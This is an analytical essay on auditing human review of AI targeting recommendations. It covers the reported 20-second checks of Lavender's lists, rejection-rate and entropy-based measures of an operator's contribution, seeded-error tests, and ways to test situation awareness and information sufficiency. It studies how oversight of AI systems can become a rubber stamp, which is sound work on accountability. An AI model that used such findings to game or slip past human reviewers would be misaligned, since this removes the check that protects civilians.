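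The strongest reply to the 20-second figure is that further stages of review followed. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an Israeli military source lists these stages as intelligence work, planning, legal review and a commander's authorisation, with a possible reassessment in real time afterwards. He says that the film's interviewees typically knew only the first stage. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports the film-makers' answer that their sources included people who took part in final authorisations.

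A long approval chain helps correct a wrong identification only if someone later in the chain checks the identification again. If the first analyst wrongly labels a man a Hamas operative, a lawyer who weighs the expected deaths against the value of killing an operative has taken the label for granted. The military source says that legal advisers review the intelligence as well as the plan. That would answer this objection if they did so for junior suspects in October 2023. In B.'s account, the only remaining check is the examination of civilian harm. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

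The evidence for the single check is testimony from several officers, while the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own work. The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said that mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after the first week or two, but according to the others, the army approved Lavender for general use at about that time.

The officer's 20-second figure has since appeared in coverage of Iran. In Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), the technology journalist Jacob Ward says that Israel approved killings in 20 seconds in Gaza and that the same systems are now being used over Iran. Even if he is right about the software, the figure is not a measurement of how long anyone took to review a target in Iran.

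### Dividing a day by its targets

When nobody has published review times, critics often estimate them from strike totals. For example, CSIS reports that the American campaign in Iran struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives about 86 seconds per target, but this assumes that one team reviewed every target in turn and did no work before the day began. If several teams worked in parallel, or reviewed targets in advance, the time spent on each could be much longer.

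| Teams working all day | Targets first reviewed that day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| 1 | 200 | 7.2 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 72 minutes |

The same total could reflect either a glance or more than an hour of study. An army that has planned for a war may have built most of its target files months or years earlier, and is likely to use them on the opening day. However, this earlier work should count only if someone has checked that it is still accurate. According to satellite analysis that Livingstone cites, the school at Minab was once inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade when the missile struck.

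Sometimes it is unclear what the total counts. In 2026 an executive of the Israeli arms company Elbit showed a slide at a London conference crediting Tzayad, a battlefield software system, with 850,000 "real-time intelligence targets" between October 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, responded that nobody could examine so many in detail for the risk to civilians, and that even 50 a day is hard to do well. Elbit then said that the number covered overall operational data and system activity, and was not a count of actual enemy targets. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, includes both statements. If Elbit's correction is right, a rate calculated from the total can't show how carefully people reviewed targets.

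Bryant's estimate of 50 a day doesn't specify how many people would do the work. An auditor needs to know how many reviewers work each shift and how experienced they are. According to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, one Israeli veteran told the newspaper Haaretz that after 7 October, reservists who had never served in intelligence sat in the Targeting Directorate looking for minor targets. Adding such people raises the calculated average time per target, but a novice may need far longer than an experienced analyst to reach the same standard.

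### Should there be a minimum review time?

A short decision time can show that a reviewer did not examine all the evidence. Suppose a target file contains a three-minute video and 480 words of text. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the text takes two minutes, so the whole file takes five. A reviewer who approves it in 20 seconds could have read about 80 words and seen none of the video. Unless the reviewer had studied the file beforehand or watched the video at high speed, the log shows that they did not examine most of the evidence. An approval after six minutes does not show that the reviewer examined the file, because they might have spent the time waiting for an aircraft.

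This suggests a simple rule, under which the software accepts no approval until a minimum time has passed. Its main advantage is that a long list of targets would take much more staff time to approve. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, or one ten-hour day for some 20 analysts. At 15 minutes each, it takes 9,250 hours, or more than six weeks for the same 20 analysts. The army would have had to find more analysts, shorten the list or wait. A minimum could also protect reviewers from their superiors. B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets and shouted at the staff, and an analyst can resist that pressure more easily when the software does not yet allow approval.

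A minimum review time does not guarantee scrutiny, because people can wait without looking. A timer would have made B.'s check longer without changing the question he asked. Delay can also do harm, since soldiers under fire may need the strike and the reviewer's picture of a street gets older during the wait. A minimum suited to a planned attack on a house would make a defence against incoming rockets useless. Commanders may also come to treat an official minimum as the right amount of time for every case, including the difficult ones.

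These objections apply more to a single minimum review time for all attacks than to minimums in general. An army could set a separate minimum for each type of planned strike, based on how long its own trained analysts need to review a typical file, and exempt defences against incoming fire. The minimum should apply only to approvals, since a reviewer who sees a playground in the picture has no reason to wait before refusing. An approval faster than the minimum would trigger an inquiry, but meeting the minimum would not count as evidence of scrutiny.

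The inquiry should also look at how the times are spread, because very different patterns can have the same average. If a hundred decisions average three minutes, each might have taken three minutes, or 90 might have taken 20 seconds and the other ten 27 minutes each. The second pattern could come from good reviewers who dealt quickly with obvious cases and spent the rest of their time on hard ones, or equally from people who examined a case only when a superior was watching. To tell these apart, the auditor would have to grade the cases by difficulty without knowing how long each took, then check whether the harder ones received more time. If the times bunch just above the minimum regardless of difficulty, the reviewers were probably just waiting until they could press the button.

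### What a rejection rate can mean

Rejections don't prove that a reviewer is independent, even though a reviewer who never rejects anything looks like a rubber stamp. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. A second reviewer ignores the evidence and rejects 12.5% of all recommendations at random. Both reject about 125 recommendations.

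| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 80 | about 12 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 45 | about 113 |
| Total rejected | 125 | 125 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 | about 88 |
| Errors among the 875 approvals | 2.3% | 10% |

Both reviewers have a rejection rate of 12.5%. The random reviewer's approvals are no more accurate than the program's original list, so this person has only added delay.

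The general relation shows why the rate reveals so little. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then:

rejection rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The log records only the rejection rate, the left-hand side of the equation. Even if a good test has established that *e* is 10%, a rejection rate of 12.5% over 1,000 recommendations could come from a reviewer who catches all 100 errors and wrongly rejects 25 good recommendations, or from one who catches no errors and rejects 125 good ones.

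Rejection rates are even harder to interpret when the software is very accurate. If 99% of recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer rejects only 1% of them and is hard to distinguish from someone who approves everything. Assuming errors occur at random, a perfect reviewer would have nothing to reject in about 37% of batches of 100 recommendations. The chance that a perfect reviewer would approve every recommendation drops below 5% only after about 300 recommendations. A small unit might not handle that many cases of one type in a whole operation, and requiring more rejections would mostly make reviewers reject correct recommendations.

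A rejection rate can, however, prove that errors got through. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer rejects only 20, at least 80 errors got through, even if every rejection was correct. For a list with Lavender's reported error rate of 10%, any rejection rate below 10% would have shown that reviewers were approving people marked by mistake. An auditor could establish this without opening any target files, as long as the error rate was accurate and applied to the same list.

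Changes in the rejection rate can also be informative when the auditor knows how the software changed. Suppose officers lower the threshold, as B. described, and the share of wrong recommendations doubles from 10% to 20%. The careful reviewer in the table would now reject 160 wrong recommendations and 40 right ones, so the rate should rise from 12.5% to 20%. If it stays at 12.5% and the reviewer still rejects 5% of right recommendations, the reviewer is catching fewer than half of the errors. Catching a somewhat smaller share may be reasonable, because people rated close to the threshold are likely to be harder cases. But a rate that stays the same when the list gets worse suggests that nobody is reading the list.

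All of this requires figures that armed forces seldom release. The military source quoted by JNS said that "numerous" proposed strikes in Gaza were cancelled or not approved because of the risk to civilians. He did not say how many, or how many strikes were proposed, so nobody can calculate a rejection rate from his statement. The officers Abraham quotes do not give a rate for Lavender either. A count of cancelled strikes would not be enough anyway, since a commander who calls off an attack because children are in the building has controlled the harm but may never have questioned whether the man inside was a militant.

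Elbit's slide also listed more than 46,000 joint strikes based on real-time intelligence, about 5% of the 850,000 supposed targets. Someone could easily present the other 95% as an impressive rejection rate, but a target can go unstruck because it moved, because no weapon was in range or because the software logged it twice. A usable rate would count only recommendations that a person examined and declined, with the reason and stage recorded for each. Even then, telling a careful reviewer from one who rejects at random would require later investigation or seeded tests to establish which recommendations were wrong.

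## How much did the person add to the machine's recommendation?

A person can be necessary to a decision without adding anything to it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human roles in AI systems, defines a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs in order to produce a decision. B., the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, fits that definition if no strike went ahead without his approval, yet he said he had no added value. Two methods are meant to measure what someone in his position adds. One is to calculate it from a log of what the machine advised and what happened, and the other is to plant errors and count how many the person catches.

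### Contribution as leftover uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone learns it. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero, and a result that goes one way 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. Their score for the person is a ratio:

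score = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the outcome, engage or hold, and *Y* is the machine's advice. *H*(*Z*) is the total uncertainty in the outcome, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the advice. The score is 0 if the advice determines the outcome and 1 if knowing the advice does not help predict it.

Suppose a machine advises engaging half the objects it examines and holding fire on the rest, and the person departs from its advice equally often in each direction. The outcomes also split evenly, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit. If the person departs from the advice 2% of the time, the leftover uncertainty is

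−0.02 × log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 × log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

and the score is 0.14.

| Person | Departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0% | 0 |
| Rarely disagrees | 2% | 0.14 |
| Sometimes disagrees | 10% | 0.47 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 |

An outside auditor could calculate Douer and Meyer's measure of a person's causal influence from two columns of a log, the machine's recommendations and the person's decisions, without seeing any target files. But someone who ignored the recommendations and flipped a coin would get the highest possible score, because the coin-flipper does have full causal influence over the decisions. An auditor who uses the score as evidence of control therefore also needs a measure of accuracy.

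The score also depends on which objects the log includes. In Douer and Meyer's example, the weapon's operator can also engage objects that the machine has dismissed. Lavender, by contrast, passed on only the people it had marked. In a log of 1,000 "engage" recommendations, the advice never varies, so knowing it removes no uncertainty about the person's decision, and anyone who rejects even one recommendation scores 1. The careful reviewer and the random reviewer, who each rejected 125 of 1,000, would both score 1. If the log also included 99,000 objects that the machine had scanned and dismissed, and neither reviewer engaged any of them, both would score about 0.08. An auditor therefore has to decide which objects to count before comparing scores.

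Douer and Meyer used the model to calculate how much an ideal operator would contribute, one who knows how good the machine is and combines its advice perfectly with their own observations. The operator's score drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator at telling targets from lookalikes. The score is higher if the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently. For example, an officer who worries much more about civilians than the designers did would have good reason to overrule the machine often. With a machine three times as sensitive, the score rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the operator's and the machine's thresholds for engaging differ more than tenfold.

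The model does not account for time, so it can give someone who must approve each shot the same score as someone who can only veto it, although a veto is worthless if the missile arrives before the person can use it. The model also assumes that behaviour is stable, so a reviewer who is careful in the morning and approves everything at night gets one score for the whole day. An auditor should therefore calculate the score for each shift.

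### What people contributed and what they felt

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the ideal score with people's actual scores. (The expanded formula printed there subtracts the wrong entropy; the 2018 version is correct.) Sixty students played quality inspectors, judging from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. A red or green light showed them a machine's recommendation. Half the students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart. Everyone judged 100 items with a good machine and 100 with a poor one, then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, 30 students with the hard rectangles used two good machines, one of which raised the alarm far too readily.

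| Student's task | Machine | Ideal score | Actual score | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good, but too quick to alarm | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Students with the hard task and the good machine intervened much more than they should have, and in the first experiment their decisions were less accurate than the machine's alone. Their higher score went with worse decisions even though they were paid volunteers trying to get it right, so the coin-flipper objection also applies in practice.

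Averaged over each of the six groups, the felt contributions follow the actual scores closely, with a correlation of 0.94. This does not necessarily conflict with the driving experiment, in which people's ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour, because averages can hide errors in individual ratings. An investigator usually has only one operator to question, so those errors matter. The students' ratings also depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed, so an operator who says "I relied on the system" may be describing their opinion of the system rather than their own part in the decision.

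A low score can also be the right one. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies an Israeli cheese factory where a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty and the operator presses a button to wash it. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty, and the detergent ruins the milk. Operators remember correctly about 90% of the time whether a tank is full, but the alerts are so reliable that even when an operator suspects a false alert, the tank is empty 99.8% of the time. A needless check costs 750 shekels and a ruined tank costs 5,040, so the ideal operator always follows the alert and scores zero.

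The researchers then asked five employees about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and lost 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the action was mostly correct. The shift supervisor held the man fully responsible, and the two managers and a production worker judged him about as harshly. Five people in one dairy are weak evidence, but a laboratory experiment had a similar result. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, had one participant watch another work with an automated aid, and the watchers gave too little weight to what the machine could do. People who investigate a wrongful strike also judge someone else's work with a machine, so they may make the same mistake.

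The dairy operator's zero depends on how much a ruined tank costs compared with a needless check, though. Checking a suspected false alert is worthwhile if the tank costs more than about 440 times as much as the check, and in the dairy the ratio was under 7. Many people would consider bombing the wrong family far more than 440 times as bad as another quarter of an hour of surveillance, so very accurate software is not enough to excuse a reviewer who adds nothing.

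The score is an average over many decisions, so a court cannot use it to examine one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for single events: the share of the information that came from the person's own observation, and how reasonable the action was given everything the person knew. In the paper's example, a machine reports a signal. The machine's report alone would make a real signal 72% likely, the person's own observation alone would make it 1% likely, and the two together make it about 8% likely. The person rejects the alert, but the signal turns out to be real. By the paper's formulas, 79% of the information came from the person, and the rejection was still entirely reasonable. The calculation assumes that the person took in the contrary evidence and weighed it correctly, which the parties to a trial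 over a strike may dispute.

### Planting known errors

A seeded test supplies the accuracy measure that the entropy score lacks. The examiner knows which recommendations are wrong, so rejecting a wrong one counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm. The sensitivity index *d′* ("d-prime") combines the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0. The careful reviewer, with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, has a *d′* of 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. The random reviewer, with 12.5% for both, has a *d′* of 0. The index therefore distinguishes the two reviewers, which the rejection rate and the entropy score could not do.

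*d′* does not show how willing a reviewer is to object. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2.5 who is very reluctant to hold up a strike might object to 1% of sound recommendations (false alarms) and fewer than 60% of faulty ones (hits). An auditor should therefore ask for both rates as well as *d′*.

Many airports already run seeded tests during ordinary work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags. Many countries require these tests, which help identify screeners who miss too many threats. Some of the inserted images look unrealistic, which could weaken the test because screeners may learn to spot the insertion instead of the weapon.

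The choice of error matters even more in targeting. If an examiner had planted women's names in Lavender's list, B. would probably have caught nearly all of them, because he checked only the target's sex. He would have caught far fewer if the planted names had belonged to men who had been given a militant's phone.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the first experiment on this, published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and American airport screeners show the effect too. It occurs partly because searchers become less willing to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand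 how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that hits and false alarms both fall, and that people answer "nothing there" faster and look at fewer objects. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes the effect mainly to drifting attention.

These findings probably apply to reviewing good targeting software, because its errors are rare, although most of the experiments involve looking for an object in a picture rather than weighing intelligence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short runs of trials in which the object appeared often and people got feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Forcing people to slow down didn't help, which is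 another reason not to expect a minimum review time to produce much scrutiny.

The effect also complicates the test. If 1,000 recommendations contain 10 real errors and an examiner adds 50 planted ones, the share of errors rises from 1% to almost 6%. This may make reviewers more alert, in which case the test overstates their performance on an ordinary day. To avoid this, the examiner must plant few errors, so results take longer to collect. The table assumes that a reviewer handles 50 cases a day, that 1% of them contain planted errors, and that the reviewer catches 80% of those errors.

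| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the true hit rate | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 100 |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% | 500 |

After 100 working days, the examiner still can't tell a reviewer who misses one error in nine from one who misses one in three. Pooling a whole unit's results gives a usable figure much sooner, but it hides the unit's weakest member. The pooled figure may therefore be more useful to a treaty body or a parliament, which cares about the force as a whole, than to a commander deciding whom to retrain.

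### Should anyone seed a live target list?

Testing analysts with planted targets is more dangerous than testing baggage screeners with projected images of guns. A screener who misses a projected gun lets a harmless bag through, but an analyst who approves a planted target may have approved an attack on a real place, and something has to stop the order before it reaches a launcher. Software could withdraw each planted file as soon as the analyst answers, but a fault in it could kill people who were on the list only because the examiner put them there. The tests also take time from real cases. Analysts who know about them may mistake a real error for a planted one, reject it and tell nobody, leaving the error in the database for the next analyst.

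Live seeding is easiest to justify at an early stage of a planned strike, when analysts are checking labels and their answer cannot by itself release a weapon. It is hard to defend at the final authorisation. It would be reckless in missile defence, because a false track could trigger an interceptor launch or distract the crew from a real missile.

In a simulator, the examiner can plant as many errors as they like without endangering anyone. However, the analysts know they are being tested, so the results show their ability rather than their usual performance. Replaying old cases is more realistic because the files contain real errors from the software or the intelligence. But the examiner can use only errors that were later discovered, and these may be easier to spot.

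A second reviewer can check live cases, as an alternative to planting test cases, by working from the same file without seeing the first reviewer's answer. There is some support for this in medicine, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. If the file also leaves out the machine's recommendation, comparing the two reviewers' answers gives some idea of how far the recommendation sways people. Suppose first reviewers agree with the machine 98% of the time and blind reviewers reach the machine's answer only 85% of the time. The gap may come partly from deference to the machine and partly from useful information that the blind reviewers lacked, so someone has to examine the disputed cases.

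Blind review can also provide an estimate of how many errors nobody found. Suppose two reviewers check the same list separately and each finds 80 confirmed errors, 64 of them the same. If their misses are independent, the list contains about 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 errors. Together they found 96, so both missed about four. But suppose the list contains 100 errors and 76 of their finds coincide because both reviewers tend to overlook the same things. The estimate then falls to about 84, the number they found between them, and omits the other 16. Two analysts who work from the same outdated map are likely to miss the same errors, however carefully they read it.

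## How can anyone tell what the operator knew?

A seeded test counts the errors an analyst catches, but it doesn't show why the analyst missed the others. The analyst may have overlooked a detail in the image, or noticed it but misunderstood it. The detail may also have been missing from the image, in which case the fault lies with whoever supplied the image.

Situational awareness is what an operator perceives, understands and expects about the events around an engagement. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divided it into three levels, and most tests follow her scheme. The table shows the three levels for a ship's officer watching an unknown aircraft.

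| Level | What the officer needs to know | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | The aircraft's height, speed and signals | Is it climbing or descending? |
| Understanding | What these facts mean together | Which aircraft on your screen is most likely to be a threat? |
| Anticipating | What will happen next | Where will it be in two minutes? |

A mistake in perception can cause mistakes at the other two levels. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988, believed the plane was descending towards them when it was climbing. An officer who believes this can reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion.

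### Three ways to test awareness

Endsley's own test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), interrupts a simulation and questions the operator. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 earlier reviews and give the recommended procedure:

1. Researchers work out with experts what the job requires a person to know, and write questions on all three levels.
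2. The operators do three to five practice runs.
3. The simulation runs for at least three minutes, then stops at a random moment, and the screens go blank.
4. The operators have up to two minutes to answer about 10 to 15 questions from memory.
5. The simulation resumes and stops again three to six minutes later, with at least two or three stops in all.
6. The researchers compare the answers with what was true in the simulation at each stop, and score each level separately.

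Separate scores help locate a problem. An officer who knows every aircraft's altitude but picks the wrong one as a threat has trouble with understanding, and a clearer altitude display won't help. Critics object that the test may measure memory instead of awareness, though Moens and colleagues report a meta-analysis that found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. Operators may also learn from the questions what to watch for after the simulation resumes.

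In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on while a researcher asks the operator one question at a time. The operator can put off answering until a convenient moment. The researcher records the answer and how long it took. Because the answer may be on the screen, a fast, correct reply shows that the operator either knew it or knew where to look. Loft, Morrell and Huf (2013), in *Using the situation present assessment method to measure situation awareness*, used SPAM to question people who were deciding whether to engage enemy vessels from a simulated submarine. Letting operators postpone is a weakness, because they may answer mostly in calm periods, when they are least likely to have lost track of events.

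The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate themselves afterwards. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists its ten ratings. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity (*D*), four concern the attention the person could supply (*S*), and three concern understanding (*U*). The score is

SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

Suppose each rating runs from 1 to 7. An operator who has mistaken an airliner for a fighter, and is sure of it, might rate every demand at 2 and everything else at 6. The score would be 18 − (6 − 24) = 36. A colleague who has identified the airliner correctly but finds the situation confusing might rate every demand at 6, supply at 6 and understanding at 4. That gives 12 − (18 − 24) = 18, half the score of the operator who was wrong. An operator who fails to notice that a situation is complicated gets a higher score, and the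 formula does not compare the ratings with the facts.

### How well the tests work

Reviewers judge these tests partly by their sensitivity, the share of studies in which a test detected an expected difference in awareness, such as between novices and experts. Moens and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85.5% for SAGAT across 152 studies, rising to 94% in the 64 that used it as intended, and 64% for SPAM. These figures describe comparisons between groups or conditions, not the share of operators whose awareness a test measures correctly.

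SPAM also disrupted people's work more. Six of 15 studies found that it harmed performance or increased workload, while none of 11 found such an effect for SAGAT. However, all the evidence that Moens and colleagues cite for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Self-ratings do much worse. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART scores and answers to factual questions. The ratings correlate better with confidence and workload, and people who have just succeeded at a task tend to rate their awareness more highly. In one study that measured knowledge and confidence separately, SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. Researchers still use SART. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) describes an experiment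 in which participants twice left the room during a simulated convoy mission, had to catch up quickly when they returned, and then rated their own awareness with SART. If some of them missed a change while they were away, they would probably not have reported it, because they didn't know about it.

Good awareness doesn't guarantee good decisions. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which means awareness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, calls the association moderate. A weak link gives a commander choosing how to train a unit a reason to measure decisions directly. It matters less to someone assessing human control, because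 most definitions of meaningful control require knowledge as well as a good result. A person who approves a strike without knowing what is in the building doesn't meet those definitions, even if the strike happens to be lawful.

### An experiment with drone pilots

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested working pilots from Wing, a drone-delivery company, on a simulator of its operations around Dallas. The drones flew themselves, and each pilot supervised all of them from two monitors. One hour-long session aimed for 25 to 30 drones in the air, and another aimed for 80 to 100. Six pilots took part in the larger session. Crewed aircraft approached during both sessions, and after about 52 minutes the weather turned bad enough that the pilots were supposed to pause operations.

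Each session had 18 awareness questions, three in every ten minutes. One, about which nearby aircraft was behaving most erratically, tested understanding. The others tested anticipation, such as whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. Adams and colleagues report that the pilots had good to very good awareness in every condition and conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

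Six people are too few to support that conclusion, because a study that small could easily miss a real decline. The questions came at the same points in every ten-minute block, so the pilots could have prepared for them. None of the questions tested perception. The approaching aircraft were not meant to make pilots pause operations, so someone who always answered that nothing would change might have got most of the anticipation questions right. Wing also helped design the study and has an interest in letting one pilot supervise many drones. To show that one person can supervise a hundred armed drones, an army would need harder questions, random timing and an outside examiner.

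Workload is not a reliable substitute for such questions. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles in a simulated inspection task. Awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, but 30% of the participants showed no correlation between the two. An investigator therefore can't assume that an operator lost track of events just because the night was busy.

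### Evidence from a real attack

Researchers cannot blank the screens of a crew under attack to test what the crew knows. Even one question distracts the operator from the attack, and it may alert them to something they had missed, which changes the decision the researcher wants to study. Answers are also harder to score in a real engagement than in a simulator, because nobody may yet know the correct ones, such as whether an aircraft is an airliner. Operators can rate their own awareness afterwards, but by then they may already know what the weapon hit, which could affect their ratings.

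Armed forces can use these tests in exercises. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes an exercise that paused twice a day until staff members had answered a questionnaire on their monitors. After a real attack, investigators have to use whatever traces remain.

Recordings of an operator's screens show what information was available, but they are better evidence of what the operator didn't know than of what the operator knew. For example, if no screen showed children in a courtyard and nobody mentioned them, the operator probably didn't know they were there. If a screen did show them, the operator may have been looking elsewhere.

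Eye tracking can narrow this gap by recording where a person looked, but it measures only perception, and imperfectly. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) points out that people can look at something without taking it in. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation. Glasses and changing light also interfere with the equipment. Some researchers hope that other sensors will help. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes an attempt to predict all three levels of situation awareness from six body sensors worn by 31 people in an aircraft simulator. Even a model that worked in the simulator might misinterpret signals caused by the stress of combat.

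Recorded speech, such as an operator saying "he's turning away", can reveal what the operator understood and expected. But people say aloud only a small part of what they know, and an experienced crew may leave the obvious unsaid. Experts can listen to recordings and rate the crew's awareness, though Moens and colleagues found that raters often agree less about awareness than about other skills.

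Interviews held soon afterwards can fill in what nobody said at the time. Investigators should question crew members separately, preferably before the crew learn what the weapon hit, and replay the recordings only after questioning them, because a replay may supply details that the operator never noticed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even then, people are poor at recalling details of their past thoughts. They may also fear punishment. Moens and colleagues cite the further danger that, after an accident, investigators will use "lost situation awareness" as an accusation instead of asking why the person misunderstood the situation.

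### When the display is wrong

Information sufficiency is whether the operator had enough information, and recent enough information, for the judgement required. It needs a separate assessment because an operator can understand a display perfectly and still be misled by it. If a screen labels a school as a barracks, an operator who calls it a barracks has read the screen correctly but is wrong about the building. An assessor should therefore compare the operator's answer with both the screen and the building. If the answer matches only the screen, the information was at fault. If it matches neither, the operator probably misread the screen.

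| Check | Question for the assessor | How the operator could be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what produced each item? | Three reports may all repeat one informant |
| Age | When did someone last confirm it? | The target has moved, or the building has a new use |
| Resolution | Could anyone see the decisive detail? | At half a metre per pixel, a person seen from above fills about one pixel |
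| Conflicting reports | Did any evidence point the other way? | The software reduced a disagreement to one label |
| Stated confidence | How often are ratings like this one right? | "95%" may describe the match to a shape, not the chance of a lawful target |
| Raw data | Could the operator open the original image or recording in time? | A firm label hid a blurred picture |
| Known elsewhere | What did other people or databases have that the screen lacked? | The warning reached another desk |

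How old information can acceptably be depends on what it describes. A vehicle at 40 km/h travels almost 700 metres in a minute, while a picture of a bridge may stay accurate for months. A building's use can change while its outline stays the same, so a recent image is not enough if the description attached to it is old, as with the apparently outdated data on the school at Minab.

The effect of confidence ratings on analysts needs its own test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified aircraft, then could reconsider after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. The advice came with high or low confidence and could be wrong in either case. An army could use the same design to find out whether its analysts follow the evidence or the confidence rating.

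Information can also be missing from one screen but visible on another a few metres away. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, 2019) describes a submarine control room where the sonar console showed a contact's bearing and how fast it was changing, but the console for working out the contact's movements did not. The operator of the second console had to ask for this information and wait. In a test of awareness, this gap in the equipment would have looked like the operator's failing.

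The checklist doesn't specify how much information is enough. Investigators can test this by showing the stored display to trained analysts who don't know the outcome and giving them as much time as the original operator had. If most of them also approve the attack on the school, the information was probably insufficient, but if most refuse, the operator had enough to refuse too. The analysts must not come from the office that built the target file, because they may share its assumptions.

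### Judging without the machine

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose a much stricter standard in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that opposes autonomous weapons. They would require a commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians, and to weigh the military aim against the harm, "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Without that information, the commander would have to hold fire.

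The standard exists because a person who can judge a target only by trusting the machine's judgement can't serve as a check on it. The reported use of Lavender would fail the standard, since officers did not have to look at the intelligence behind a name. An analyst who recognises a tank in ordinary video might come close to meeting it, even if software had drawn a box around the tank.

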